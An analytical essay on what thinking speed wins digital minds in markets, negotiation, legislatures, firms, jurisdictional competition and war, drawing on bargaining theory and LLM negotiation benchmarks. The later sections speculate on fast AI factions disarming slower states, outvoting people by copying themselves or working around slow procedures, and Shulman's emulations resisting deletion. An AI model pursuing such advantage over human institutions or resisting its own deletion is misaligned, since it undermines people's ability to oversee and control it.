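Cutting the large model's response time from 1,302 to 713 milliseconds raised its return by more than half. Cutting another 90 milliseconds reduced its accuracy so much that the return fell by half. The smaller model was faster but lost money, and making it even faster increased its losses because it made bad trades sooner.

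In *Street Fighter*, a model with 3 billion weights did best. It took 195 milliseconds per move and beat larger, slower models as well as a 1.5-billion-weight model that took 142 milliseconds. The game accepts only about five actions a second, so responding in less than 200 milliseconds brought no further benefit.

These results show that the best speed depends on the task, but not how much speed earns in real markets. Kang and colleagues chose how quickly prices worsened for slow agents, and their best trader's response time was about 15,000 times as long as the median winning margin in London. A return of 26.5 per cent in a day is also implausibly high. A firm at the 90th percentile of those Baron and colleagues studied earned about 89 per cent in a year.

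A newer test leaves out rivals and measures only whether an answer comes in time. *StreamDecisionBench* (Lin and Wang, 2026) gave models a stream of events from settings such as a call centre or an assembly line, where each decision stays in force until the next one arrives. A call recorder, for example, has to pause while a customer reads out card details. When response time did not count, OpenAI's Astra model made the right decision 99.9 per cent of the time. When it did count, the right decision was in force only 49.5 per cent of the time, because the situation often changed while Astra was thinking. Jev, a commercial model that answers in 0.23 seconds, scored 62.4 per cent when response time did not count and 58.5 per cent when it did.

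In the best system, a fast model made each decision and Astra corrected it afterwards, which kept the right decision in force 69.5 per cent of the time. A business that needs quick reactions may therefore do better with a simple, fast system and a slower mind to supervise it than with one mind that does everything at top speed.

Lin and Wang also give a formula for the cost of delay. If a model always answers correctly but each answer takes L seconds, and the correct decision changes K times in a period of H seconds, the share of time lost is

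KL/H

as long as each answer arrives before the next change. Their scenarios average about 22 changes in two minutes. A delay of one second therefore costs about 18 per cent of the time, a tenth of a second costs 1.8 per cent, and a hundredth costs 0.18 per cent. Each tenfold increase in speed gains a tenth as much as the one before, so a buyer soon has little reason to pay for more.

That limit depends on what causes the changes. Weather and machinery change at the same rate however fast anyone thinks. But if the changes come from other digital minds, such as competitors altering their offers, then doubling everyone's speed doubles K and halves L. The loss stays the same, as in Henson's Red Queen race. A market that rewards promptness can therefore become a speed contest even if no rule gives the prize to whoever comes first.

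### Which markets would resemble a stock exchange

Trading may be a poor model for other markets because exchanges are designed to reward whoever acts first. Most buyers want an accountant who gets the figures right or a factory that delivers enough parts, and a lead of a few microseconds is worth nothing to them. Even in share trading, the winnings from speed are small. The estimated $5 billion a year is about 0.005 per cent of world output, though it leaves out currencies, bonds and other assets that trade in a similar way.

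The objection is right about most work, but some parts of a digital economy would also reward speed, because many minds would learn of an opportunity at about the same time, only one or a few could take it, and the order of arrival would decide who did. Sales of scarce tickets and spare computing capacity can work like this, as can patents and discoveries that bring credit only to the first person to publish. In online advertising, by contrast, advertisers have a fraction of a second to bid for each space, but the space usually goes to a high bidder among those who meet the deadline, so bidding earlier than necessary brings no advantage.

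Fast thought should matter most in races for patents and discoveries, because the work takes real thinking. But a lead in thinking time decides a race only if it is large compared with the variation due to luck. Suppose two rivals each need 100 subjective days of thought followed by a series of experiments, and the length of the experiments varies by about a day either way. One rival thinks at s = 1,000 and the other at s = 2,000. The faster one finishes thinking 72 minutes sooner, which raises its chance of winning only from 50 per cent to about 51. At s = 1 and s = 2, the faster one would have a lead of 50 days.

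## How to work out what speed wins in negotiation

The benefit of speed is less obvious in a negotiation than in a patent race, because neither side can finish a negotiation until the other agrees. Hanson expects the faster side to gain a lot. He argues that a faster em can out-think the other side, and that the private gain from doing so is larger in more important negotiations. He infers that leaders of large organisations would run faster than their subordinates.

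If faster thinking raises one side's share of the gains by one percentage point, that side gets an extra £100 when there is £10,000 to divide and an extra £1 million when there is £100 million. Whether faster thinking changes the share at all is less clear. In the standard theory of bargaining, both sides can already work out their best strategy, and the split depends on how much each loses by waiting.

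### Bargaining by alternating offers

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who have to agree on how to split a pie. They take turns proposing a split until one accepts the other's proposal. The pie is the surplus, meaning what the two sides together gain by making a deal. If a seller would take as little as £60 for a bicycle and a buyer would pay up to £100, the surplus is £40.

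Suppose the surplus is £100, each side needs a day to make a counteroffer, and each values money 1 per cent less for every day it is late. Whoever proposes wants to keep as much as possible without being refused. If the proposer's share is x, the other side could refuse, propose tomorrow and get x then, which is worth 0.99x today. So the proposer offers 0.99x and keeps x. Since the two shares add up to £100, x is about £50.25. The other side accepts £49.75 at once, because both can work out that waiting would bring nothing better. Proposing first is worth little here because the other side can soon propose too, which members of a legislature often cannot do.

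The same reasoning works when the two sides differ. Let r be a side's impatience rate, the fraction of value it loses per day of delay, and let D be the number of days between its rejecting an offer and making its own. Let x be side 1's share when side 1 proposes, and y its share when side 2 proposes. Each proposer leaves the other side just willing to accept:

y = x e^(−r₁D₁)

1 − x = (1 − y) e^(−r₂D₂)

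When delays are short, e^(−rD) is very close to 1 − rD, and x and y are nearly equal. The first equation then gives x − y ≈ r₁D₁x, and the second gives x − y ≈ r₂D₂(1 − x). Setting these equal gives

side 1's share = r₂D₂ / (r₁D₁ + r₂D₂)

A side therefore does well if refusing an offer hurts it little and hurts the other side a lot. When both sides take equally long to reply, the delays cancel out and only impatience matters. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989) conclude in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* that "it always pays to be more patient".

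### A mind at s = 1,000 against a person

Speed could change either quantity in the formula. A fast mind might need less calendar time to prepare a counteroffer, which would lower its D. It might also experience each calendar day as a thousand times as long, which could raise its r.

| What differs | Fast mind's r, relative to the person's | Fast mind's D, relative to the person's | Fast mind's share |
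|---|---|---|---|
| Only its replies are faster | 1 | 1/1,000 | 1,000/1,001, or 99.9% |
| Only its impatience is greater | 1,000 | 1 | 1/1,001, or 0.1% |
| Both | 1,000 | 1/1,000 | 1/2 |

If the person needs a day to prepare a counteroffer, the mind needs 86 seconds. If both dislike a given delay equally, the mind loses almost nothing by refusing an offer, so it gets nearly everything. The result could reverse if the two sides could reply only at a daily meeting and the mind discounted in subjective time. Waiting nine hours would then bother the mind as much as waiting a year bothers the person. If the mind is both quicker to reply and more impatient, the two effects cancel, because each of its counteroffers takes as much subjective time as the person's.

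The 99.9 per cent figure depends on very small sums. Suppose there is £1 million to divide and both sides discount at 5 per cent a year. The formula gives the person £999. Refusing would cost them about 14 pence in lost interest, and their counteroffer could win only about 14 pence more. The person accepts a thousandth of the gains because they are certain the mind will never yield more than pennies. Anyone who saw even a one in 50,000 chance of getting another £10,000 would do better to refuse.

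People often bargain as if they were less certain than this. In many laboratory experiments, they agree to even splits whatever their discount rates, and they reject low offers even when refusing costs them money.

### Does a faster mind have to be more impatient?

Much of the cost of delay depends on calendar time, even for a mind at s = 1,000. Lenders charge interest and landlords charge rent by the month, however long the month feels to the borrower or tenant. If a mind can borrow at 5 per cent a year against the money it expects from a deal, a day's delay costs it a day's interest, the same as it costs a person who can borrow on the same terms. Its impatience therefore affects when it spends the money more than how hard it bargains.

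Evidence from people supports this emphasis on when the money arrives. Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) reports an experiment in which people exchanged offers quickly, but each disagreement delayed payment by a week or a month. The experimenters randomly assigned people different delays and found that patience was a significant source of bargaining power. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations in which more patient buyers also got lower prices, though those buyers may have differed in other ways.

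A mind can also pause after it sends an offer and restart when the reply arrives, so that the wait takes no subjective time. Pausing matters even more if waiting costs a fixed sum instead of a percentage, because Rubinstein showed that the side with the lower fixed cost per period then takes all or nearly all of the surplus. Today's chips imply a cost of $20 per subjective hour for a humanlike mind. One that kept running at s = 1,000 through a day's wait would therefore spend $480,000 on hardware, and most people could easily outlast it. Pausing removes almost all of that cost, and the person might then spend more on waiting than the mind does, for example on a lawyer.

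Pausing does not stop interest from building up or another buyer from turning up overnight. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, treat this risk of breakdown as a separate reason to settle. The risk usually threatens both sides equally, which brings their impatience rates closer together.

Some fast minds would still have good reason to hurry. An economy that doubles every month, as Hanson expects, offers a return of about 2.3 per cent a day. A person who can only save in a bank account paying 5 per cent a year loses about 1/170 as much by waiting. If the two exchange offers once a day, the formula gives the fast mind less than 1 per cent of the surplus. The person's advantage disappears if they can invest in the fast economy too, because a day's delay then costs both sides 2.3 per cent. So parties who use the same capital markets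 seem unlikely to differ a thousandfold in impatience, and the result depends mainly on how quickly each side replies.

### A slow side can make a fast side wait

The formula treats slowness as a weakness because it assumes that the person can reject an offer immediately but needs a day to make another. Many people would instead take a day to answer any offer and then either accept it or send a counteroffer, in which case their slowness is an advantage.

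If the person rejects the mind's offer, the counteroffer goes out at once and the mind answers it in 86 seconds. If the mind rejects the person's offer, it must wait a day to learn whether the person will take its own. Refusing is now cheap for the person and expensive for the mind. With D standing for the time each side takes to answer, the fast mind's share becomes

r₂D₁ / (r₁D₂ + r₂D₁)

With equal impatience, that is 1/1,001. If the mind also discounts in subjective time, it is about one in a million.

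*A Rubinstein bargaining experiment in continuous time* (Leng, 2023) tested a similar arrangement with human players. After making an offer, a player had to wait for a set time before making a new one or accepting the other side's. In theory, a longer wait should raise that player's share, because the other side gains nothing by making a counteroffer that the waiting player can't yet accept. In the experiment, a longer wait and greater patience each raised a player's share, though the two together had a weaker effect than expected.

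A fast mind could try to escape this by making an offer that lapses after a minute. The person would then have to decide at once and prepare any counteroffer afterwards, which restores the mind's advantage. But this works only if the person believes the offer will really lapse, and a mind that would still gain from the deal tomorrow has a reason to repeat the offer then. Binmore and colleagues describe a related model of deals made quickly by telephone, in which a bargainer can threaten to leave if the other side refuses. The other side believes the threat in only some of the model's equilibria.

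The person may also have another offer. Binmore and colleagues show that when both sides are equally patient, an alternative deal affects the outcome only if it is worth more than the bargainer would get without it. The bargainer then gets exactly what the alternative is worth. So if another buyer would leave the person with £300,000 of the £1 million, the fast mind has to match that, however quickly it replies. Having several fast minds compete for the same customer would probably help the customer more than being good at bargaining.

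### Preparation, better deals and early commitments

The players in Rubinstein's model know the size of the surplus and each other's impatience, so they have nothing to find out between offers. Hanson's idea of out-thinking someone applies where players still have things to work out. If a person takes a day to reply, a mind at s = 1,000 has 2.7 subjective years to study their past contracts, rehearse arguments and plan answers to every likely counteroffer. The first subjective week will probably help more than the last, and thinking may not reveal some facts, such as the lowest price the person would accept.

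Preparation helps a negotiator only if it leads to good moves. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) compared what language models believed about their negotiating partners with the offers they made each turn. It found that modelling a partner and carrying out a strategy over many turns were separate abilities. Extra time to study an opponent might therefore help less than Hanson's argument suggests, at least for models that are poor at using what they learn.

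More thought can also enlarge the surplus. A contract with ten open terms, each with ten possible settings, has ten billion versions. A fast mind could search many more of them for one that both sides prefer, perhaps with a later delivery date in return for a lower price. The slower side would share in this gain, so the negotiation is not purely a contest. A person on the slower side still has to understand the proposal before signing it, and may need several days to check a contract that took the mind a subjective year to devise.

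Speed could matter most when the first binding commitment wins. If one side could commit itself to accepting no less than 80 per cent, the other's best option would be to take 20. Binmore and colleagues follow the economist Thomas Schelling in doubting that bargainers can often make such commitments, since the other side can dismiss a threat that would hurt whoever carried it out. Commitment is harder still for a fast mind, which can reconsider a thousand times before the person replies. A slow institution may also have committed itself years earlier, through a law or a fixed price list, in which case a newcomer cannot commit first, however fast it runs.

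The slower side can also rent faster hardware. Below the top cheap speed, ten subjective hours of negotiation cost about $200 in hardware at any speed, which both sides would gladly pay for a deal worth millions. Hanson likewise expects slow ems to move temporarily to faster hardware for meetings. Once both negotiators run at the same speed, the formula again gives an even split, as in Henson's Red Queen race. But the race costs little when they need the speed only during a meeting.

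### Experiments with AI negotiators

Language models now negotiate with each other in large numbers, which makes some of these ideas testable. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew whether demand for a product was high or low bargained with a seller who did not. They had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment. The instructions usually told both agents how much of a deal's value each side kept after every round of delay. The experiments changed several things separately:

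| What changed | Effect on the buyer's share of the surplus |
|---|---|
| Reasoning effort of GPT-5.2: low, medium or high | No significant change |
| Whether GPT-5.2 or the weaker GPT-5-mini was the buyer when they met | About 17 percentage points |
| Which of two companies' best models was the buyer | 7 to 18 points |
| Stated patience, in matches between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini | About 40 points |

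More reasoning led GPT-5.2 to agree in fewer rounds but didn't change the split. Of these results, this one comes closest to testing out-thinking, and it doesn't support Hanson's claim. But in the medium-effort matches the model played against itself, so the experiment seems to have raised both sides' effort together, which would hide any advantage from thinking longer than the other side.

The stronger model did have an advantage. As a seller against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.2 conceded 35.2 per cent of the surplus, while GPT-5-mini conceded 52.3 per cent when their roles were reversed. GPT-5.2's average profit as the seller was $931, compared with $680 for GPT-5-mini. It won by settling more slowly, holding out for 0.43 rounds longer.

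Patience had the largest effect, in the direction Rubinstein's theory predicts. Across all nine models, each playing against itself, buyers took 71 per cent when they were much more patient than the seller and 40 per cent when the seller was much more patient. The theoretical benchmarks were 91 and 13 per cent, so the models stayed closer to an even split. The main experimental factors explained only about 15 per cent of the variation in shares, and patience accounted for 90 per cent of that explained portion.

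In these experiments, the instructions gave each agent's patience as a number, and no agent suffered from an actual wait. Liang and Xu point out that a company can therefore choose how patient its negotiator is, separately from what delay costs the company. The owner of a fast mind could likewise appoint a negotiator that doesn't discount in subjective time. Vaguer instructions may not work. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) described leverage and time pressure in words, and most of the models barely adjusted. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extreme prices, and models conceded more when their position was strong than when it was weak.

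Other experiments confirm that the choice of model can matter, but larger models don't always do better. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees. The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when Opus 4.5 represented the seller instead of the smaller Haiku 4.5, and for $2.45 less when Opus represented the buyer. The median price was $12. People represented by Haiku and people represented by Opus rated their deals as equally fair. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) also found that larger models got better prices, but *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) found no consistent link between size and performance.

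A result showing that a stronger model negotiates better doesn't show that a faster one would. The stronger model may find a move that a weaker one would miss however long it thought, and running the weaker model faster would not help it find that move. *Project Deal* could not have shown an advantage for speed, because the software gave agents their turns at random. Haiku, the smaller model, would normally be the faster of the two, and it got worse prices.

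A mind can close a deal in fewer rounds by conceding early, without thinking any faster. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), the model Doubao 2.0 Pro conceded early and closed deals in 2.1 rounds on average, but it scored only 0.55 on the benchmark's measure of surplus. Claude Opus 4.6 took 4.4 rounds and GLM 5.1 took 5.0, and both scored at least 0.75.

Fewer studies have looked at response time itself. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) gave people AI help in a bargaining game with 60-second turns. Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better in simulations but took more than 40 seconds to respond, so the study used Gemini 2.5 Flash, which took about 10.6 seconds. Even that delay led some players to act on their own instead of following the AI's advice. Speed was valuable here because people had set a short deadline.

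*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) gave pairs of GPT-5.1 agents between four and six minutes to agree on a hiring contract. When the agents received only the total time at the start, they closed 12 of 300 deals. When they received the remaining time at every turn, they closed 97, using almost the same number of words per negotiation. They did better because they knew how much time was left, not because they thought faster.

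Researchers could test this directly by matching two copies of the same model under the same deadline and running one on faster hardware. The fast modes now on sale would make this fairly easy. In some matches, the faster copy could use its spare time to reason for longer, which would test Hanson's claim. In others, it would have to reason only as much as the slower copy and reply sooner, which would test the effect of D. If the faster copy gained only when it reasoned for longer, a slower negotiator could get much the same benefit by insisting on a later deadline.

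## How to judge what speed wins in politics and conflict

Two negotiators get nothing until both agree, but a legislature can bind the members it outvotes, and an army can take what its opponent refuses to give. A fast mind that doesn't need everyone's consent may gain more from its speed than it would at the bargaining table. Much of politics, however, runs on dates that nobody can bring forward by thinking faster. Four questions help an analyst judge a particular setting:

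| Question | Speed helps most when | Speed helps least when |
|---|---|---|
| Who may propose? | The first to file gets heard | A lottery or a rota picks the proposer |
| Who must consent? | A bare majority, or nobody | Everyone affected has a veto |
| What runs on a fixed calendar? | Decisions happen as soon as someone is ready | Votes, hearings and notice periods have set dates |
| Can force settle the matter? | A first blow can disarm the other side | The slower side controls the territory and the power supply |

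### What the right to propose is worth

In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Baron and Ferejohn (1989) modelled how members of a legislature divide benefits among their districts. In the simplest version, a lottery picks one of n members to propose how to divide a fixed budget. The members vote on the proposal immediately, without amendments. If a majority accepts, the bargaining ends. Otherwise a new lottery picks the next proposer, and the delay may reduce the money's value.

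Before each lottery, every member has the same prospects and so expects 1/n of the budget. Let δ be the fraction of its value that money keeps when it comes one round later. A member will then vote for any offer of at least δ/n. The proposer needs (n − 1)/2 votes besides its own, offers that many members the minimum, and keeps

1 − δ(n − 1)/2n

With 101 members and no discounting (δ = 1), the proposer gives 50 colleagues 1/101 of the budget each, or about 1 per cent, and keeps 51/101, or about 50.5 per cent. The other 50 members get nothing. A member who isn't the proposer gets half a per cent on average, so the right to propose is worth 50 per cent of the budget.

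Speed can help a fast mind win this prize only if the legislature hears whoever files first. In a lottery, the fast mind has the same 1 in 101 chance as everyone else, and on a rota it waits its turn.

If one member always files first, the prize is even larger, because everybody knows who will propose next. *Predictability and Power in Legislative Bargaining* (Ali, Bernheim and Fan, 2014) gives an example with two rounds. Alice proposes today, and everyone knows that Carol will propose tomorrow, in the last round. Carol will keep everything, since the others would gain nothing by refusing her. So Bob will accept a penny from Alice today, and Alice keeps the rest. The same happens over many rounds, however much the members discount delay, if the members who certainly won't propose next have enough votes to pass a proposal. A rota known in advance therefore removes the reward for speed but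 still gives the first proposer everything. Unpredictable lotteries, vetoes and the right to amend all share the money more widely.

Competing for the right to propose can also cost as much as the prize is worth. In *Recognition for sale* (Ali 2015), members bid for that right and pay their bids even if they lose, much as rivals in a filing race pay for their hardware whoever wins. If no single member has a veto, the winner takes the whole budget, but equally matched members together spend as much on the race as the budget is worth. Only a member with a cost advantage can expect a profit. If £100 million is at stake and one faction can reach any given speed for 80 per cent of what its closest rival would pay, its expected profit is £20 million. *Proposal power and majority rule in multilateral bargaining with costly recognition* (Yildirim 2007) finds that the right to propose is worth less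 when more members must consent, so identical members waste least on the race under unanimity.

Real proposers take less than the model predicts. In *Bargaining in Legislatures*, Frechette, Kagel and Lehrer (2002) had groups of five people divide $25, which shrank by a fifth after each failed vote. The model predicts $17 for the proposer and $4 for each of two partners. In the proposals that passed, proposers averaged $8.30 and the next-highest share averaged $6.62. When members could amend proposals, the averages were $6.21 and $5.47. Yildirim cites evidence that members of the US congressional transportation committee have used their proposal power to win extra projects for their districts. That power came from their committee seats, and they could not have gained it by thinking faster.

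### Races to be heard first

Some institutions do reward whoever files first. When several parties challenged the same federal order in different US appeals courts, the case used to go by law to the court that received the first petition, so lawyers raced to file in the court they thought would favour them. The Fifth Circuit's *Mobil Oil Exploration Co., Petitioner, v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, Respondent* (1987) describes one such race. Mobil said it had filed one second before its opponent. The opponent said Mobil had filed four-tenths of a second too early, before the commission posted its order. Both sides had filed before anyone could have read the order. The two courts settled the race with a coin toss, and the judges predicted that later races would use "laser transmissions".

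In 1980 ACUS, a federal agency that advises on administrative procedure, proposed a random draw to choose the court whenever rival petitions arrived within ten days of an order. *28 USC 2112* now requires one. The first draw, on 23 August 1988, covered nine petitions in seven courts (Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation, *Multi Circuit Petition Report*, 2012). Mead (2024), in *Choice of Forum for Judicial Review of Agency Rules*, calls the lottery "a clear improvement" and would extend it to lower courts.

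The institution ended this speed contest with a simple rule, but eight years passed between the proposal and the first draw. That would be 8,000 subjective years to a mind running at s = 1,000. A fast faction could win a lot under a bad rule before a slow institution replaced that rule.

When places are given out by queue, arriving early matters more than thinking quickly. British MPs who want to introduce a "ten-minute rule" bill must collect a slot in person, and Pinkerton reports in *Inside Westminster's most competitive 10 minutes* that some have camped overnight to be first through the door. It also helps to have other people who can queue. In 1986 an MP complained that four ministerial aides had queued for the slot on Budget day and that one of them had secured it for a colleague (Hansard, 1986).

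The best opportunities for MPs outside the government to pass a bill are assigned by lottery instead. PoliticsHome reports that 395 MPs entered the ballot for 20 places in 2019, and that all seven private members' bills that became law in the 2019–21 session came from it. The House of Commons also stops MPs who queue for ten-minute rule bills from getting ahead of the ballot winners. They can't give notice of these bills until after the fifth Wednesday of the session (Hansard Society, 2022).

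### Very fast bosses

Speed might bring power inside an organisation even when nobody is racing to file something first. Hanson thinks one very fast em might fill the top thousand or more management posts in a large organisation, because a single mind can coordinate work that would otherwise take many meetings. All the front-line managers would report to this boss and run at its speed during meetings. At s = 1,000, the boss could hold an hour-long meeting with each of 1,000 managers in one calendar hour, and each manager would be away from other work for less than four seconds.

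Hanson expects faster ems to be richer, because they would have some choice in how they used their time and that time would be worth more. A rich boss could own much of the firm, which would reduce conflict between owners and managers. If fast ems were richer, won arguments and held the key posts, other ems would probably come to see speed itself as a sign of high status. He also expects bosses to hide their feelings while requiring subordinates to reveal theirs.

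This would be a very unequal society, but speed would not be the only cause. The owners choose the boss and decide whether to pay for its hardware, so the boss may be fast because it got the job, rather than the other way round. Hanson also accepts that one em doing many jobs would be less well suited to each and would lose time switching between them. The firm gains if better coordination outweighs those drawbacks, even if no rival firm is competing with it on speed.

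### Competition between jurisdictions

A country can also gain power by growing faster than its neighbours. Shulman (2010) argued in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that countries that restrained productive emulations could quickly lose ground to one that did not.

Shulman's argument is mostly about copying and self-sacrifice. An employer could save an emulation when it was most alert, run a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this might make such work several times more productive. The employer could also train thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. Emulations that feared deletion would resist, so Shulman expected them to lose out to "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members would give up their lives for shared aims.

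A country that banned these practices would grow more slowly. Suppose two economies start at the same size, but one doubles every four weeks and the other grows at 90 per cent of that rate. After about two and a half years, the first is ten times as large. With today's doubling time of about 15 years, the same lead would take 500 years. Shulman thought the leading country might then be able to disarm the others, or that they would drop their restrictions to keep up. He added that superorganisms might accept a war that killed 90 per cent of their members, because they could replace the dead with copies.

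In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replied that shared values are hard to maintain and that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains. An em could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer earn enough to cover its expenses. This is a good objection to superorganisms, but it doesn't refute the argument about jurisdictions, since a country that banned such contracts would still lose the growth they made possible.

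The same reasoning applies to a limit on speed only if the limit reduces growth. A country that kept its minds at human speed could run more copies instead, and would lose only where work had to be done in sequence or where a prize went to whoever finished first. If the limit reduced its growth rate by 1 per cent instead of 10, its rival would need about 25 years to become ten times as large. The country would have time to notice and change course, or to seek a treaty, which Shulman thought trusted copies could help to police.

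### Decision speed in war

War is the strongest case for speed. An attacker does not have to get the enemy's consent or wait for a vote, and victory can bring territory and hardware. Much military writing on speed starts from John Boyd, an American fighter pilot who became a strategist. He described combat as a cycle, the OODA loop, in which each side repeatedly observes, orients itself, decides and acts. According to War Room (2026), a US Army War College publication, Boyd's idea was to go through this loop faster than the enemy, creating dilemmas too quickly for the enemy to deal with. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed*, an opinion article, argues that the loop is limited to human speed as long as a person makes the decision.

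Other writers think this gives speed too much credit. According to HCSS (2025), a Dutch research centre, Boyd thought that speed alone was not enough and that the real advantage came from disrupting the enemy's understanding of events. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI* warns that the risks of current AI make speed a less desirable measure of performance. Johnson argues that the spread of military AI makes human involvement in strategic decisions more important. A fast system that misreads the situation makes its mistakes sooner. For example, the small trading models lost more money as they sped up.

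The American and Israeli campaign against Iran in 2026 gives some evidence from a real war. Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. According to RUSI, a British defence institute, their commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, credited AI tools with cutting work that used to take hours or days to seconds. Airwars' *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026) found that the campaign hit about twice as many targets in its first days as Israel's bombardment of Gaza did.

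It is hard to tell how much of this pace came from faster decisions, because two large air forces attacked at once and could choose many of the first targets in advance. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* argues that people have misunderstood the part AI played in the American strikes. The pace also dropped, though the software had presumably not become slower. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* gives a total of more than 13,000 targets by 9 April, an average of about 325 a day, or a third of the first day's rate.

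Movement limits what faster decisions can achieve. Suppose a commander needs ten hours to approve a target and an aircraft needs two hours to reach it. Even an instant decision would make the whole operation only six times as fast. A mind at s = 1,000 would decide in 36 seconds, so running it at s = 1,000,000 would save only about 36 seconds of an operation that takes just over two hours.

Supply is a tighter limit. Small Wars Journal puts the US stock of its main Patriot interceptor, a missile that shoots down other missiles, at 2,330 before the Iran war. US forces fired between 1,060 and 1,430 of them in 39 days, a rate that would have used up the rest in 25 to 47 days. Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026) reports that the US received only 172 Patriot interceptors in fiscal year 2026. US forces also launched more than 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles, while the US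 had bought an average of 86 a year over the previous decade, according to Army Times' *US munitions depleted by Iran war will take years to restore*. CSIS's *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories* put the Patriot stock below 1,000 after fighting had resumed.

These shortages did not decide the war. Analysts cited by Army Times thought the US had enough munitions for any plausible course of the Iran conflict, and worried more about a second war in the western Pacific. But in a long war between well-matched powers, faster targeting would use up munitions sooner, and whoever had more factories would then have the advantage. Fast minds could help design better missiles and production lines, but workers or robots would still have to build them.

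Cyber conflict avoids most of these limits, because an attack can spread without aircraft or missiles. A thousandfold lead in thinking speed could be decisive when each move depends on the opponent's last one, as when an intruder and a defender fight for control of a network. The search for weaknesses beforehand is easy to divide among copies, so the number of copies may matter more there than their speed. Some steps in defence, such as installing updates, also stay slow. In January 2003 the Slammer worm infected most of the vulnerable computers on the internet in about ten minutes, using a flaw that Microsoft had published a fix for six months earlier. The worm was a tiny program that did no thinking, and installing the fix would have helped its victims more than thinking faster.

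Speed would be most dangerous if it let one side disarm the other before it could respond. A slower state could protect itself by preparing automatic responses, at the risk of starting a war by accident. ARI's *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show* proposes a delay of at least five seconds before non-urgent lethal decisions so that a person can review them. Five seconds is 83 subjective minutes at s = 1,000, so a military that followed this rule while its enemy did not would be at a large disadvantage in any fight where those seconds mattered.

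### What a slow majority can do

Fast factions face a serious obstacle when force does not settle a dispute, because most political resources do not grow with subjective time. A mind at s = 1,000 lives through 4,000 subjective years between elections held four years apart, but it still casts one vote in each. Its title to a piece of land still covers the same land. People may accept a law because they had time to read it and object, and a government that acts before they can do so may lose their support. Whoever controls the building that houses the mind's hardware, or the building's power supply, can also switch the mind off.

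A majority can also refuse to speed up its procedures. It can set dates for votes, require notice, draw lots and limit how much anyone may submit. In 2015 the Italian senator Roberto Calderoli used software to write 82,730,460 amendments to a constitutional reform bill. The Local explains that the program varied them by changing punctuation marks or single letters. At one second each, the Senate would have needed more than two and a half years to read them without a break. Adnkronos' *Italy's Senate speaker says over 70 million amendments to key reform bill* (2015) reports that Calderoli withdrew about 10 million and the Senate's speaker, Pietro Grasso, rejected the rest, saying he had to respect the parliamentary calendar.

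The speaker could easily recognise that flood as obstruction. A fast faction would do better to submit one excellent amendment. If the rules require a week's notice, a mind at s = 1,000 has 19 subjective years to study the bill, predict objections and work out which members it could persuade. A fast mind can therefore arrive better prepared even when fixed dates prevent it from acting first. The majority could hire fast advisers of its own, though it would have to trust advice it had no time to check.

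Slow procedures restrain a faction only if it needs something that the procedures grant, such as public money or legal title. A faction that could support itself in another country, or defend its hardware by force, would have less reason to wait. A faction can also get around slow procedures by copying itself. If every copy gets a vote, it can gain a majority even if all the copies run at human speed, so the rule on who counts as a voter may matter more than any rule on speed.

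### Telling speed from numbers and wealth

Fast factions will often also be large and rich, so their victories don't show that speed was the cause. The effect of size is the easiest to estimate. Snyder, Ting and Ansolabehere (2001) find in *Legislative Bargaining* that a member's power is proportional to its votes in a version of Baron and Ferejohn's model where some members hold more votes than others. On that basis, a faction with 20 of 101 votes should expect about 20 per cent of the budget.

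A change in the rules can then separate the effect of speed. Suppose this faction wins 70 per cent while the legislature hears whoever files first, and 25 per cent after it switches to a lottery. Filing first added 45 points, and the faction's votes account for another 20. The remaining 5 might come from money, skill or better preparation, though preparation may also depend on speed. To test that, the legislature could publish bills too late for anyone to study them at length before the vote. The Iran campaign offers no such comparison, but a war game could if two equal forces differed only in how long their commanders took to decide.

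The effect of wealth is harder to separate from the effect of speed, because wealth buys speed. But a filing race may last only a few minutes, and a poor faction could afford to run as fast as a rich one for that long. If it did and still lost, the analyst should look for another advantage the rich faction had, such as a better connection to the filing office or more helpers in the queue.

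## How to find the speed that competition favours

Speed wins a great deal in a race to file first, but much less where votes have fixed dates or where concrete has to set. To find the speed that competition favours in a given line of work, an analyst can go through four steps:

1. Write down what a mind earns at speed s, given how fast its rivals run.
2. Subtract what it costs to run the mind at s.
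3. Find the speed at which one more unit adds as much to the cost as to the earnings.
4. If rivals' speeds affect the earnings, repeat this for each rival until nobody wants to change.

The right measure for comparing speeds is profit per dollar of hardware rather than profit per mind, because an owner can always spend the same money on more minds, and competition favours owners whose resources grow faster.

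### When speed and copies are interchangeable

Suppose a mind earns $30 and costs $20 to run per subjective hour of work, whatever its speed. Its profit per calendar hour is $10 at s = 1 and $10,000 at s = 1,000. But a thousand copies at human speed would also make $10,000, on the same amount of hardware. Every dollar spent brings in $1.50 at any speed, so fast and slow minds grow at the same rate and selection favours neither.

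A small advantage on either side breaks this tie. Fast minds gain market share if customers pay slightly more for early delivery, and lose it if fast hardware costs slightly more per thought.

### A best speed below the maximum

Suppose a job takes 100 subjective hours, so the hardware costs $2,000, and the finished work is worth $3,000. In an economy that doubles every month, money earns about 2.3 per cent a day, so each day of waiting costs the owner $69. Suppose also that each tenfold increase in speed adds half a per cent, or $10, to the hardware bill, perhaps because faster minds need more centrally located machines.

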